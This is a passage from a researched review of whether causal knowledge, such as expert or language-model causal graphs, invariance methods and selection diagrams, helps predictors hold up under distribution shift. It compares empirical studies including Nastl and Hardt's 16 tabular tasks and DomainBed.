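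*DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model's suggestions with statistical tests, checked for memorisation in other ways. It tested whether the model could complete distinctive sentences from the benchmark papers and name the paper that had used a given set of variables. It also ran tests with altered inputs, including on a simulated chemical plant, and found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model may have learned the arrows without being able to recite the text around them.

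Another approach is to compare a famous dataset with one that the models are unlikely to have seen. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) does this for two methods, one of which relies more heavily on the language model. The gap between the methods was smaller on the famous dataset, as one would expect if memorisation had helped the more dependent method there. But with only one pair of datasets, other differences between them could also explain the smaller gap. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues for entirely new tests.

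A memorised arrow is as good as any other if it is correct, but a high score on memorised graphs is weak evidence of accuracy on a new task, where a designer most needs help.

### Letting unreliable guesses guide the tests

Causal discovery algorithms try to learn a graph from data, and many accept an expert's arrows as fixed constraints. One wrong constraint can ruin the result. Hiremath and colleagues give an example with four variables, in which the first causes the other three and there are no other arrows. An expert wrongly insists that the first variable is unconnected to the rest. The algorithm then can't use it to explain the associations among the other three, so it connects all of them to one another. The learned graph has three false connections and none of the three true ones, even with unlimited data and perfect tests.

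A softer option is to adjust the test statistics in favour of the expert's beliefs. But the adjusted statistics no longer follow the distribution used to set the threshold, so the test's error rate is unknown.

Guess2Graph uses the expert's guesses only to decide the order of the tests. It builds on the PC algorithm, a standard method that works by elimination:

1. Connect every pair of variables.
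2. For each connected pair, test whether the two variables are independent given some set of their current neighbours.
3. If any test finds independence, remove the connection.
4. Work out the directions of the remaining connections as far as the tests allow.

With limited data, the order in which the algorithm tests connections affects the result. It tests a true connection once for every set of neighbours, and any of these tests may remove the connection by mistake. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. With four neighbours there are 16 sets, and the algorithm has a 44% chance of keeping the connection. If it has already removed two false neighbours, only four sets remain and the chance rises to 81%. Guess2Graph therefore starts with the connections that the expert believes are false. If the expert is wrong about one of them, the algorithm can still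 keep it after testing.

Hiremath and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the method finds the right graph (up to equivalent graphs) however bad the guesses are. This assumes that all common causes are recorded and that the data show no accidental independences. For limited data, they prove that if the expert is right about each pair at least half of the time, the guesses on average do not reduce the chance that gPC-Guess, a redesigned version of the algorithm, finds all the true connections and no others. This chance rises with the expert's accuracy. The proof treats the expert's errors as independent from pair to pair, although a real expert who misunderstands one variable will probably get several of its connections wrong.

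The proof compares gPC-Guess with guesses to the same algorithm without them. The standard algorithm runs the most reliable tests first, which is useful, but gPC-Guess gives up this ordering to respond faster to the expert. In simulations with 20 variables and 100 cases, it needed an expert who was right about 70% of the time to outperform the other methods. With experts who were wrong more often than right, its F1 score fell by about 8%. F1 combines the share of learned connections that are real with the share of real connections that the algorithm learned.

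gPC-Guess, using guesses from the language model Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 10 percentage points higher than the purely statistical methods on 100 measurements of 11 proteins. It also outperformed the language model alone. But the protein network dates from 2005 and is one of the most widely used test cases in the field, so it may have been in Claude's training data.

The method may be less useful for designing predictors than these results suggest, because designers often care most about whether the label causes the input or the reverse, and the guesses only help to find which variables are connected. The method would also work poorly on an archive without hospital names, because the hospital is a common cause and would be unobserved.

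### Keeping several candidates

A designer who is unsure of the graph can keep all the plausible ones and train a predictor for each. Kostin and colleagues do this for tabular data. For every combination of a possible graph and a possible list of changing mechanisms, they find the largest sets of columns that would give a stable predictor, and they train one model on each set. In the skin-cancer example, someone who knows that the first symptom changes but is unsure about the second gets two candidate sets, the causes alone and the causes with the second symptom. Kostin and colleagues also train a model on all the columns, in case the shift is small.

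A few labelled cases from the place of use can then help to choose. Kostin and colleagues study this step for linear regression and propose the following procedure:

1. Split the new cases into two halves, and train a fresh model on the first half alone.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from this model's. If none is left, use the fresh model.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with lower errors.
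4. Discard every candidate that is too far from the average, and repeat from step 3 until nothing changes.

Step 2 protects against the case where every candidate in the collection is bad. Up to a constant factor, the result is never worse than the guarantee for a model trained only on the new cases.

How many new cases this takes depends on the margin Δ, the difference in error between the best candidate and the others at the place of use. With M candidates and n labelled cases, the procedure finds a predictor as good as the best candidate if Δ is at least of the order of

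log(M) / n.

The number of new cases needed therefore grows slowly with the number of candidates. It increases ninefold when the number of candidates rises from 2 to 512, and doubles when the margin is halved. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases can require a margin of the order of √(log(M)/n), which is much larger when n is large. Because the constants in these rates are unknown, a designer cannot use them to work out whether 20 cases are enough. The result also requires plenty of training data, a very good best candidate and a minimum number of new cases that grows with the number of columns.

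For two candidates, Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. If n is below some constant divided by Δ, every method has a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8 in some situations, even with unlimited training data. Whether the factor log(M) is also unavoidable for larger collections remains open. A small margin raises the n required, but it also means that choosing the wrong candidate adds little error.

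In simulations of the skin-cancer example, four new cases were enough when the shift was small or large. At medium shifts, the procedure could not reliably discard the bad candidates with four cases, and it did worse when there were more candidates. With eight cases, the errors at medium shifts were much smaller. Causal knowledge that reduces the number of candidates is therefore most valuable when new cases are very scarce.

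Kostin and colleagues also ran three experiments on real data:

- In the first, they predicted a sensor reading in the light tunnel of the Causal Chamber, the laboratory device with a known graph. They kept every set of columns that passed a test of invariance across three training environments. Their method had a low error with few new cases, and with more cases it did better than simply picking the best candidate. The model trained on all the source data had the highest error.
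- In the second, they predicted the brightness of a light source from images, using 21 simple models built on a pre-trained network. Picking the best candidate did worse than training on the new images alone, and their procedure avoided this.
- In the third, they predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. The invariance test rejected every set of columns, so they used all 512 possible sets. This experiment tests the selection step but involves no causal knowledge.

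The new environments in the tunnel and gene experiments had strong shifts, and for the genes the team deliberately chose the largest shift available. The theory predicts the biggest benefit when shifts are strong.

A designer can use the same idea to settle the direction of the arrow in the X-ray example. Suppose the designer has trained one model under each condition and wants to use the better one at a hospital where the marker is uninformative. The two models disagree on about 16% of images, and the model that uses only the opacity is right in 80% of those disagreements. In a sample of 50 images, they would disagree on about eight, and the opacity model would be right on at least five of those eight with a probability of 94%. A radiologist would need to label only the images on which the models disagree.

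### Bounding the worst case

A designer who has no labelled cases from the place of use can still ask how badly a predictor could do there. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024) formalize this problem in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. The designer supplies the training data and a selection diagram, which marks the mechanisms that may change. Many causal models of the new environment are compatible with both, and the aim is to find the predictor's highest error under any of them.

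The X-ray example is simple enough to work out the bound by hand. If hospitals may change their markers in any way but nothing else changes, the marker agrees with the diagnosis in between 10% and 90% of cases. The worst possible accuracy is then 10% for the marker-following model, 57% for the model trained under the wrong condition and 80% for predicting from the opacity alone. In larger problems, finding the bound requires a search over a parameterised family of causal models.

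A bound of this kind also shows when a rule of thumb fails. In one example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, a classifier was nearly optimal in every environment even though it didn't have the lowest training error and used variables other than the label's causes.

The bound is valid only if the diagram is correct. A designer who doubts the diagram can compute the bound under each candidate diagram and take the worst result, or mark more mechanisms as liable to change. Either approach makes the bound safer but looser, and if enough mechanisms are marked, the bound will no longer rule anything out.

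### Scaling the penalty to an estimated effect

The decision to mark an attribute as a nuisance is usually all or nothing, so a wrong decision makes the training suppress a real signal or ignore a shortcut. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, replace this decision with an estimate. They first estimate the average causal effect of each attribute on the label. During training, they compare the model's outputs for an input x and for a version x′ in which only that attribute differs, and penalise the average of

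[f(x) − f(x′) − estimated effect]².

Training can penalise the difference between the model's response to an attribute and that attribute's estimated effect. If the estimated effect is zero, the penalty discourages any response to the attribute. If it is 0.3, the penalty favours a response of about 0.3, so a small error in the estimate changes the model only slightly.

The estimates are least reliable when the shortcut is strongest. The table shows some estimates for attributes whose true effect is zero, or presumably zero for the tweets. Agreement is measured between the attribute and the label for the tweets, and between the attribute and a cause of the label for the other datasets.

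| Data and attribute | 50% agreement | 80% agreement | 99% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, common cause recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, common cause hidden | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Handwritten digits, rotation | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Tweets, author's race | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a simplified linear model with one genuine and one spurious attribute, training finds the right classifier as long as the genuine attribute has the larger estimated effect, even if the estimates are inaccurate. With more attributes, the gap between their effects must be large enough. A hidden common cause could still make the ranking wrong, since a spurious attribute with an estimated effect of 0.70 may rank above a weak genuine one.

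In the main experiments, the method usually made classifiers less sensitive to the spurious attribute than the alternatives did, and their accuracy was similar to or better than under ordinary training. An earlier method that sorts attributes into spurious and genuine missed the spurious attribute in the synthetic text when agreement was high, and then did no better than ordinary training.

The method has no guarantee for anti-causal tasks. In the X-ray example, training with perfect estimates would suppress both the opacity and the marker, since neither causes pneumonia.

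### Letting people contest a learned graph

People often find it easier to spot a wrong arrow than to draw a whole graph, so Russo and Toni have experts correct a graph extracted from the weights of a trained network. The experts can remove arrows or raise the threshold below which weak arrows disappear. The method then retrains the network, forcing it to follow the revised graph, and the process repeats until the experts have no more objections.

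Russo and Toni demonstrate the loop on census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the learned graph, a high income was a cause of both sex and age. They acted as the experts and removed the arrows into attributes that nothing in the data could cause. The table shows the results with 20,000 training rows.

| Network | Arrows | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 210 | 0.76 |
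| Common-sense rules only | 116 | 0.77 |
| Learned graph, weak arrows removed | 46 | 0.86 |
| The same, impossible arrows also removed | 30 | 0.86 |

AUC rose because the program automatically removed weak arrows. The human corrections made the graph more sensible but didn't change the score, so test data from the same source cannot show whether a correction was right. Russo and Toni acknowledge that some of their rules are debatable. For example, they ruled out any effect of income on capital gains, although people with high incomes have more to invest.

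### Open assumptions and false confidence

Defenders of causal graphs often answer doubts about a graph's accuracy by arguing that it makes assumptions visible. *Lost without a cause* reports that participants in workshops for health researchers objected that drawing a perfect graph was beyond their abilities. The commentary agrees that nobody can draw one, but argues that a carefully constructed graph at least makes the assumptions transparent and tells later researchers which variables to measure. Critics can identify a missing arrow in a graph more easily than the same assumption left implicit in a choice of columns or a penalty.

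Critics can reply that a neat diagram may look more authoritative than the guesses behind it, and practice in leading medical journals partly supports them. Besides the missing evidence and the departures from the graph described earlier, Deng and Du found that only 36% of the graphs came with a statement that the team had drawn them at the design stage. A graph drawn after the analysis can serve to justify choices already made. Guarantees in the theoretical papers carry a similar risk, because a reader may remember that a predictor is "provably stable" and forget that the proof assumes the graph is correct.

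A designer who leaves out the graph still makes assumptions. Relying on a random held-out sample means assuming that no important mechanism will change, which is wrong in many of the cases described here. The risk of false confidence is mainly a reason to show the doubts along with the graph. The designer of the X-ray model could publish both versions of the disputed arrow, with 80% accuracy under one and 57% under the other, so that critics know which arrow is most worth checking.

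## Whether causal knowledge improves predictions on new data

Researchers created most of the shifts in the earlier experiments by recolouring digits or resampling reviews until an association reversed. They then tested methods designed to withstand that reversal. These experiments show that a method can block a known path, but not how often data changes after deployment in ways that make blocking it worthwhile. Data with naturally occurring differences between regions, schools or patient groups provides better evidence.

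### Sixteen tasks from surveys, hospitals and schools

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran the largest test of this kind, on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks with tabular data. In each task, they trained models on some environments and tested them on another. The table describes six of the tasks and gives the number of features in each set.

| Label | Training cases | New cases | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
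|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | US regions outside New England | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voted for president | Three US regions | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | White respondents | Respondents of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployed | People who finished high school | People who did not | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Died in hospital | Intensive-care patients without Medicare | Patients with Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
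| Correct answer in an online exercise | About 700 schools | Ten other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

They sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a doctor. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. For diabetes, these features were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal set adds features that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may affect them too. It includes obesity, for example, because obesity raises the risk of diabetes, even though insulin treatment can also increase weight. In five tasks, they also identified anti-causal features, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task.

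Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main results. These included boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees and do well on tabular data), several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for distribution shift. They chose each model's settings using data from the training environments only, as a designer would have to without labelled cases from where the model will be used.

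Within the margin of error, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in the new one. Models using the arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as those using only the causal features in every task. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

Causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between environments either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the features. It was smaller with causal features only for predicting hospital deaths, where the model simply predicted the majority label.

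More surprisingly, adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. On their own, the anti-causal features were no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

### How large the gaps were

The size of the advantage varied a lot between tasks. In the diabetes task, the results for all feature sets in the new environment were within about one percentage point of one another, even with a constant prediction included. In the income task, the results for the feature sets spanned about 20 points.

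*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over tasks from the same collection and over five random choices of settings for each method, with the same three feature sets. The table shows accuracy in per cent for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and for a plain neural network.

| Features | XGBoost, training environments | XGBoost, new environment | Network, training environments | Network, new environment |
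|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 69.7 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | 81.9 | 73.8 |
| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

For XGBoost, the full set beats the causal set by 7.1 points in the new environment, but 6.8 of those points come from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features add only 0.3 points, and for the neural network they lower accuracy by half a point. These results are strong evidence against using only undisputed causes, but much weaker evidence against dropping a few implausible features. The two larger sets are also nearly the same in some tasks, such as food stamps, where 25 of the 28 features are arguably causal.

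### Checks for misclassified features

A few misclassified features could have made the causal sets unreliable, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with altered sets. They removed one feature at a time from the causal set and added one at a time to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random feature sets for each of 14 tasks. These and other extra runs required another 468,000 models.

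The online exercises were the only task where some feature sets clearly beat the full set, and all of those sets left out the skill that the exercise tests (rounding, for example). This is odd, because the skill surely affects whether a student answers correctly. Nastl and Hardt found that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones, but they don't settle why leaving out the skill helps.

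A selection diagram suggests two possible explanations. If schools differ only in which skills they practise, the selection node points to the skill, and knowing the skill blocks the path from that node to the answer. The skill is then a safe feature in principle, and the model probably failed because it had seen too few examples of some skills. But if teachers choose exercises to suit their students' ability, the skill becomes a collider between the school and ability. Using the skill as a feature then opens a path from the school through ability to the answer. A designer who had drawn the arrow from ability to skill would have had a reason to drop the feature or use graph surgery.

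### Did the causes themselves shift?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that these results do not contradict causal theory, because the data violate its assumptions. They re-examined charts from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relationship with the label differs between environments, focusing on three tasks with the largest gaps: income, public health insurance and voting. The relationship changed a lot for several features in the causal sets, including place of birth and race in the income task, but barely changed for many non-causal features. A model with all the features could therefore use stable signals that the causal model lacked.

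Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or there were unrecorded common causes. Another possible explanation is that a feature can be a cause and still look unstable when examined alone. Suppose the label is positive only when two causes, A and B, are both present. Among cases with A, the share with positive labels then equals the share with B. If that share is 80% in one region and 40% in another, A's relationship with the label seems half as strong in the second region, although the mechanism is the same in both.

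Whichever explanation is right, it limits what a designer can expect from causal features. Experts who consulted the literature could not find a set of recorded causes whose relationship with the label stayed stable on new data. Nastl and Hardt add that social scientists would not have expected such stability. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved students' results in Tennessee, but much less in California.

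Machlanski and colleagues also show by simulation when the ranking reverses. They generate the label as

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. With s = 1 in the test data as well, the model with all the features wins. With s = −1, the causal model does. Read as a mechanism, the equation would make r a cause of y too, so it is better to treat it as a description of associations.

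The causal model can predict better even when the association weakens without reversing. Let w be the variance of b·r, and suppose that x and r are independent with mean zero and that the noise has variance 1. The full model's squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²w, and the causal model's is 1 + s²w. These are equal at s = 1/2 for any w, so using all the features is better as long as the association keeps more than half of its strength.

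Reddy and colleagues focus on unrecorded common causes, which affect both the features and the label, and consider the case where their distribution differs between environments. In their simulation, the label y rises with the feature x within every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward. Adding a feature that reflects the hidden variable but does not cause y makes the predictions more accurate. This could explain why non-causal features help. For example, having insurance through an employer does not raise a person's income, but it gives information about the kind of job they have.

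The simulation supports this explanation better than their measurements on real data do. They estimate how much information the environment adds about the label once the features are known, and report values of about 2 for seven of eight datasets. These estimates cannot be correct, because a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit. Even a real shift of this kind would not prove hidden confounding, since sample selection or a changed mechanism can also produce one.

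### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark can show whether a model has avoided spurious features only if those features' associations with the label reverse, or become much weaker, in the test data. In benchmarks without such a change, models that are more accurate on the training distribution also tend to be more accurate on the new one, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

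In the X-ray example, the marker-following model beats the opacity model when the marker agrees with the diagnosis in more than 80% of cases. A benchmark from a hospital with 85% agreement would therefore rank the two models in the same order as the training data, while one from a hospital with 10% agreement would reverse the order.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to popular benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and conclude that many of them lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that averages can hide such shifts. Its search method finds coherent groups of test examples on which models with higher training-distribution accuracy do worse. In some benchmarks, these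 groups make up more than half of the test set. Because the method deliberately searches for such examples, its results don't show how likely a new hospital's data is to consist of them.

Benchmarks with clean labels may also understate the harm from shortcuts. Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate on data from a different distribution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that this correlation failed on coloured digits and satellite images when the training labels contained errors and spurious features were present. On the satellite images, the correlation held if training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

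These arguments explain Nastl and Hardt's results, but the results still matter in practice. Many designers face changes like the splits by region, race or type of insurance, and the researchers did not choose these splits to avoid reversals. Some associations did break, and the anti-causal features failed in two tasks, but models that combined these features with others still predicted better with them than without them. A benchmark made up entirely of reversals would show which methods still work after a reversal, but it could not show how often designers need such a method.

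### "Use only causes" and "block the paths that will change"

Nastl and Hardt tested the advice to use only the causes of the label. The theory behind it is a guarantee about the worst case. In the linear version, if θ is a set of coefficients, the causal coefficients are those that minimise

max over Q of (average loss of θ under Q),

where Q ranges over every distribution that interventions on the features could produce. The guarantee requires a record of every direct cause and a label mechanism that stays the same. It also allows interventions of any size, and protection against enormous changes is expensive if the real ones are small. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, only a strong shift made causal features the best choice. A single new environment per task says little about the worst case, so their results leave the guarantee itself intact.

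Most of this report concerns blocking the paths that are expected to change, rather than restricting a model to causes. A designer who follows this approach keeps a symptom if the disease produces it the same way everywhere, and may drop a cause if using it opens an unstable path. The two approaches differ most in anti-causal tasks such as diagnosis, where a model restricted to causes has no input.

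Nobody has drawn selection diagrams for the 16 tasks, so there is no direct test of the second approach on them. The random sets are indirect evidence, because using a diagram to drop columns is also a way of choosing a set of features. If every set was equally likely, about 250 of the 500 sets for each task omitted any given column, and about 16 omitted any given five. If a task had one or two seriously harmful columns, these sets would probably have exposed them, but that happened only for the online exercises. So for these tasks, removing a few columns according to a correct diagram would probably not have improved accuracy much.

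This evidence does not cover graph surgery or independence penalties, which change how a model uses its inputs. But graph surgery also showed no average gain in the bike-rental test, and the penalties succeeded most clearly on data shifts that researchers had constructed.

### Looking for invariance without a graph

If data from several environments are available, an algorithm can look for stable relationships itself, without a graph. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this for tables:

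1. For every set of features, test whether the relationship between the set and the label is the same in all training environments.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report the features that all of these sets have in common as causes of the label.

Step 3 is conservative. Several sets may pass by chance or because the environments are too similar, but if the true set of causes is among them, any feature common to all the sets must be a cause. As a result, the method often identifies no causes. Nastl and Hardt could apply it to six tasks. In four, it rejected every set of features, perhaps because large samples make even small differences between regions detectable. For voting, it found no causes. For unemployment, it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether they had worked the week before. Neither was in the hand-sorted causal set, and having worked last week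 is a result of having a job.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from the 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, extends the idea to images and text, where there are no named columns to choose from. A network φ turns the input X into a representation φ(X), and a final layer f predicts the label from it. Training minimises the total error over the environments, on the condition that the same f is the best one for φ(X) in every environment. In practice, a penalty replaces this condition.

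Suppose half the patients in each of two regions are ill, and the marker matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases in one region and 80% in the other. The best prediction from the marker differs between the regions, so IRM excludes the marker. An opacity means an 80% chance of pneumonia in both regions, so IRM keeps the opacity as a predictor.

With different environments, the same method can produce a model that uses the marker. Suppose the environments are the two hospitals from the first section, where 90% and 10% of patients are ill. A patient with an opacity then has a 97% chance of pneumonia at the first hospital and a 31% chance at the second, so a model that uses only the opacity violates the condition. A model that also uses the marker can give the right probability at each hospital, and because each marker occurs at only one of them, the same final layer is best at both. IRM therefore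 favours the model that the designer wanted to avoid, whereas the conditional penalty derived from the graph would rule it out.

Too few environments cause another failure. For example, one marker might agree with the diagnosis in 90% of cases in one of two regions and 70% in the other, while a second marker does the reverse. A model that counts how many markers point to pneumonia finds the same relationship in both regions: two markers mean a 95% chance, one means 50%, and none means 5%. The count passes the test and predicts better than the opacity alone, but it is useless in a third region where the markers are uninformative. Nastl and Hardt cite 2021 work by Rosenfeld and colleagues that identified major failure cases of IRM.

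Risk extrapolation (REx), a later alternative, adds a penalty on the variance of the error across environments:

total error + β × variance of the errors.

This encourages risk invariance directly, but only across the training environments. A model can lower the variance by doing equally badly everywhere.

### How these methods did against ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven collections of images, to compare nine methods under equal conditions. Earlier papers had used different networks, data splits and ways of choosing settings. With these differences removed, carefully tuned ordinary training on the pooled data matched or beat the specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

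Later results are consistent with this. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports accuracies for recognising objects in art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs. Ordinary training averaged 60.6%, REx 59.5% and IRM 58.0%. The best older methods, which do not depend on causal assumptions, gained about two points over ordinary training.

On tabular data, Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, REx and three related methods in the eight tasks with enough training environments. None improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Reddy and colleagues found that IRM had 64.9% accuracy in new environments, compared with 77.0% for XGBoost. This comparison probably exaggerates IRM's weakness, because IRM was also 14 percentage points behind XGBoost in the training environments, and random settings especially hurt a method whose results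 depend on a penalty weight.

Research since 2022 suggests several reasons for these results. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found that many methods produce representations that are invariant across the training environments but not in new ones. Kostin and colleagues add that the available environments usually do not determine which features are invariant, and that even when they do, the invariant features may predict the label poorly.

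Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that these methods can also discard genuine signals. If two signs of a disease always appear together in the training data, a network can keep only one without losing accuracy there, but it will fail wherever the other appears alone. Combining several networks makes it more likely that each sign is kept by at least one of them. This may be why ensembles, and methods that average a network's weights during training, have beaten ordinary training by a clear margin.

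The choice of training environments can matter more than the method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows this on Colored MNIST, where the test environment reverses the association between colour and label. Adding another training environment with the usual association left a large gap between the worst and the typical results, while adding one with a reversed association nearly closed that gap. A designer who knows which association might break can therefore use that knowledge when collecting data, for example by looking for a hospital where the marker and the diagnosis have a different association.

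### Pre-training and scale

Large pre-trained models complicate these comparisons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's rules do not settle how to treat pre-trained weights. If a network was pre-trained on millions of drawings, drawings are no longer an unseen environment for it. High scores may then reflect broad pre-training data rather than resistance to shortcuts.

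Training on varied data can serve a designer as well as causal knowledge, provided the data include cases where the shortcut fails. Making the model or the dataset larger does not by itself add such cases. A larger network trained on more X-rays from the same two hospitals would only approximate the predictor that follows the marker more closely. The image models that Sarridis and colleagues tested are consistent with this argument, because their accuracy on misleading backgrounds depended on their training data and hardly at all on their size.

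Some models are pre-trained on tabular data. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that their transfer to new tables improves mainly with the number of prediction tasks seen in pre-training, and much less with the amount of data. Transferring to new tables is a different ability from resisting shortcuts, and a model that learns quickly from a new table's rows will presumably learn the table's spurious associations quickly too. None of the models Nastl and Hardt compared had learned from other tables, so their results do not show whether such pre-training would narrow or widen the gap between feature sets.

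In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. This objection is an opinion, but the results on image models support it for at least one kind of shortcut.

### When the evidence favours a graph

How likely does a harmful change have to be before blocking a path pays? In the X-ray example, the marker-following model is right in 90% of cases at hospitals like those in training and in 10% where the association is reversed. If a share p of new hospitals is of the reversed kind, its average accuracy is

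90% − 80% × p,

and the opacity model's is 80%. Blocking the marker pays once p exceeds one in eight. If the marker merely becomes uninformative at the other hospitals, the threshold is one in four.

The causal features did not beat the full set in any of the 16 tasks, which gives a rough idea of how common such changes are. If harmful shifts occurred in 17% of tasks, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 16. That figure assumes the tasks are independent, but four of them come from the same census survey. The results are therefore a good reason to start with all the features on ordinary survey data, but they do not rule out a one-in-eight risk of a harmful shift.

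Knowing a particular mechanism can raise the estimate far above this background rate. Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where they think causal methods could help. One is predicting pneumonia deaths, where a model treated asthma as a sign of low risk. If doctors used that model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the intensive care that had kept them alive. This change can be foreseen without a sample of past shifts, because using the model would cause it.

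The other is predicting deaths from hospital records. Nestor and colleagues trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. The hospital changed its record system in 2008, and models trained on the raw entries became much less accurate. Models kept most of their accuracy when their inputs used experts' definitions to group different measurements of the same bodily quantity. The experts used the kind of knowledge that a causal graph contains, though they did not draw one, namely that an entry depends on both the patient's condition and the record system, which can change suddenly. Grouping the entries also removed very little information about the patient, so it reduced accuracy only slightly. Blocking a path is much harder to justify when the path carries most of the available signal, as happened when the strictly causal feature sets left out nearly all of the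 hospital measurements.
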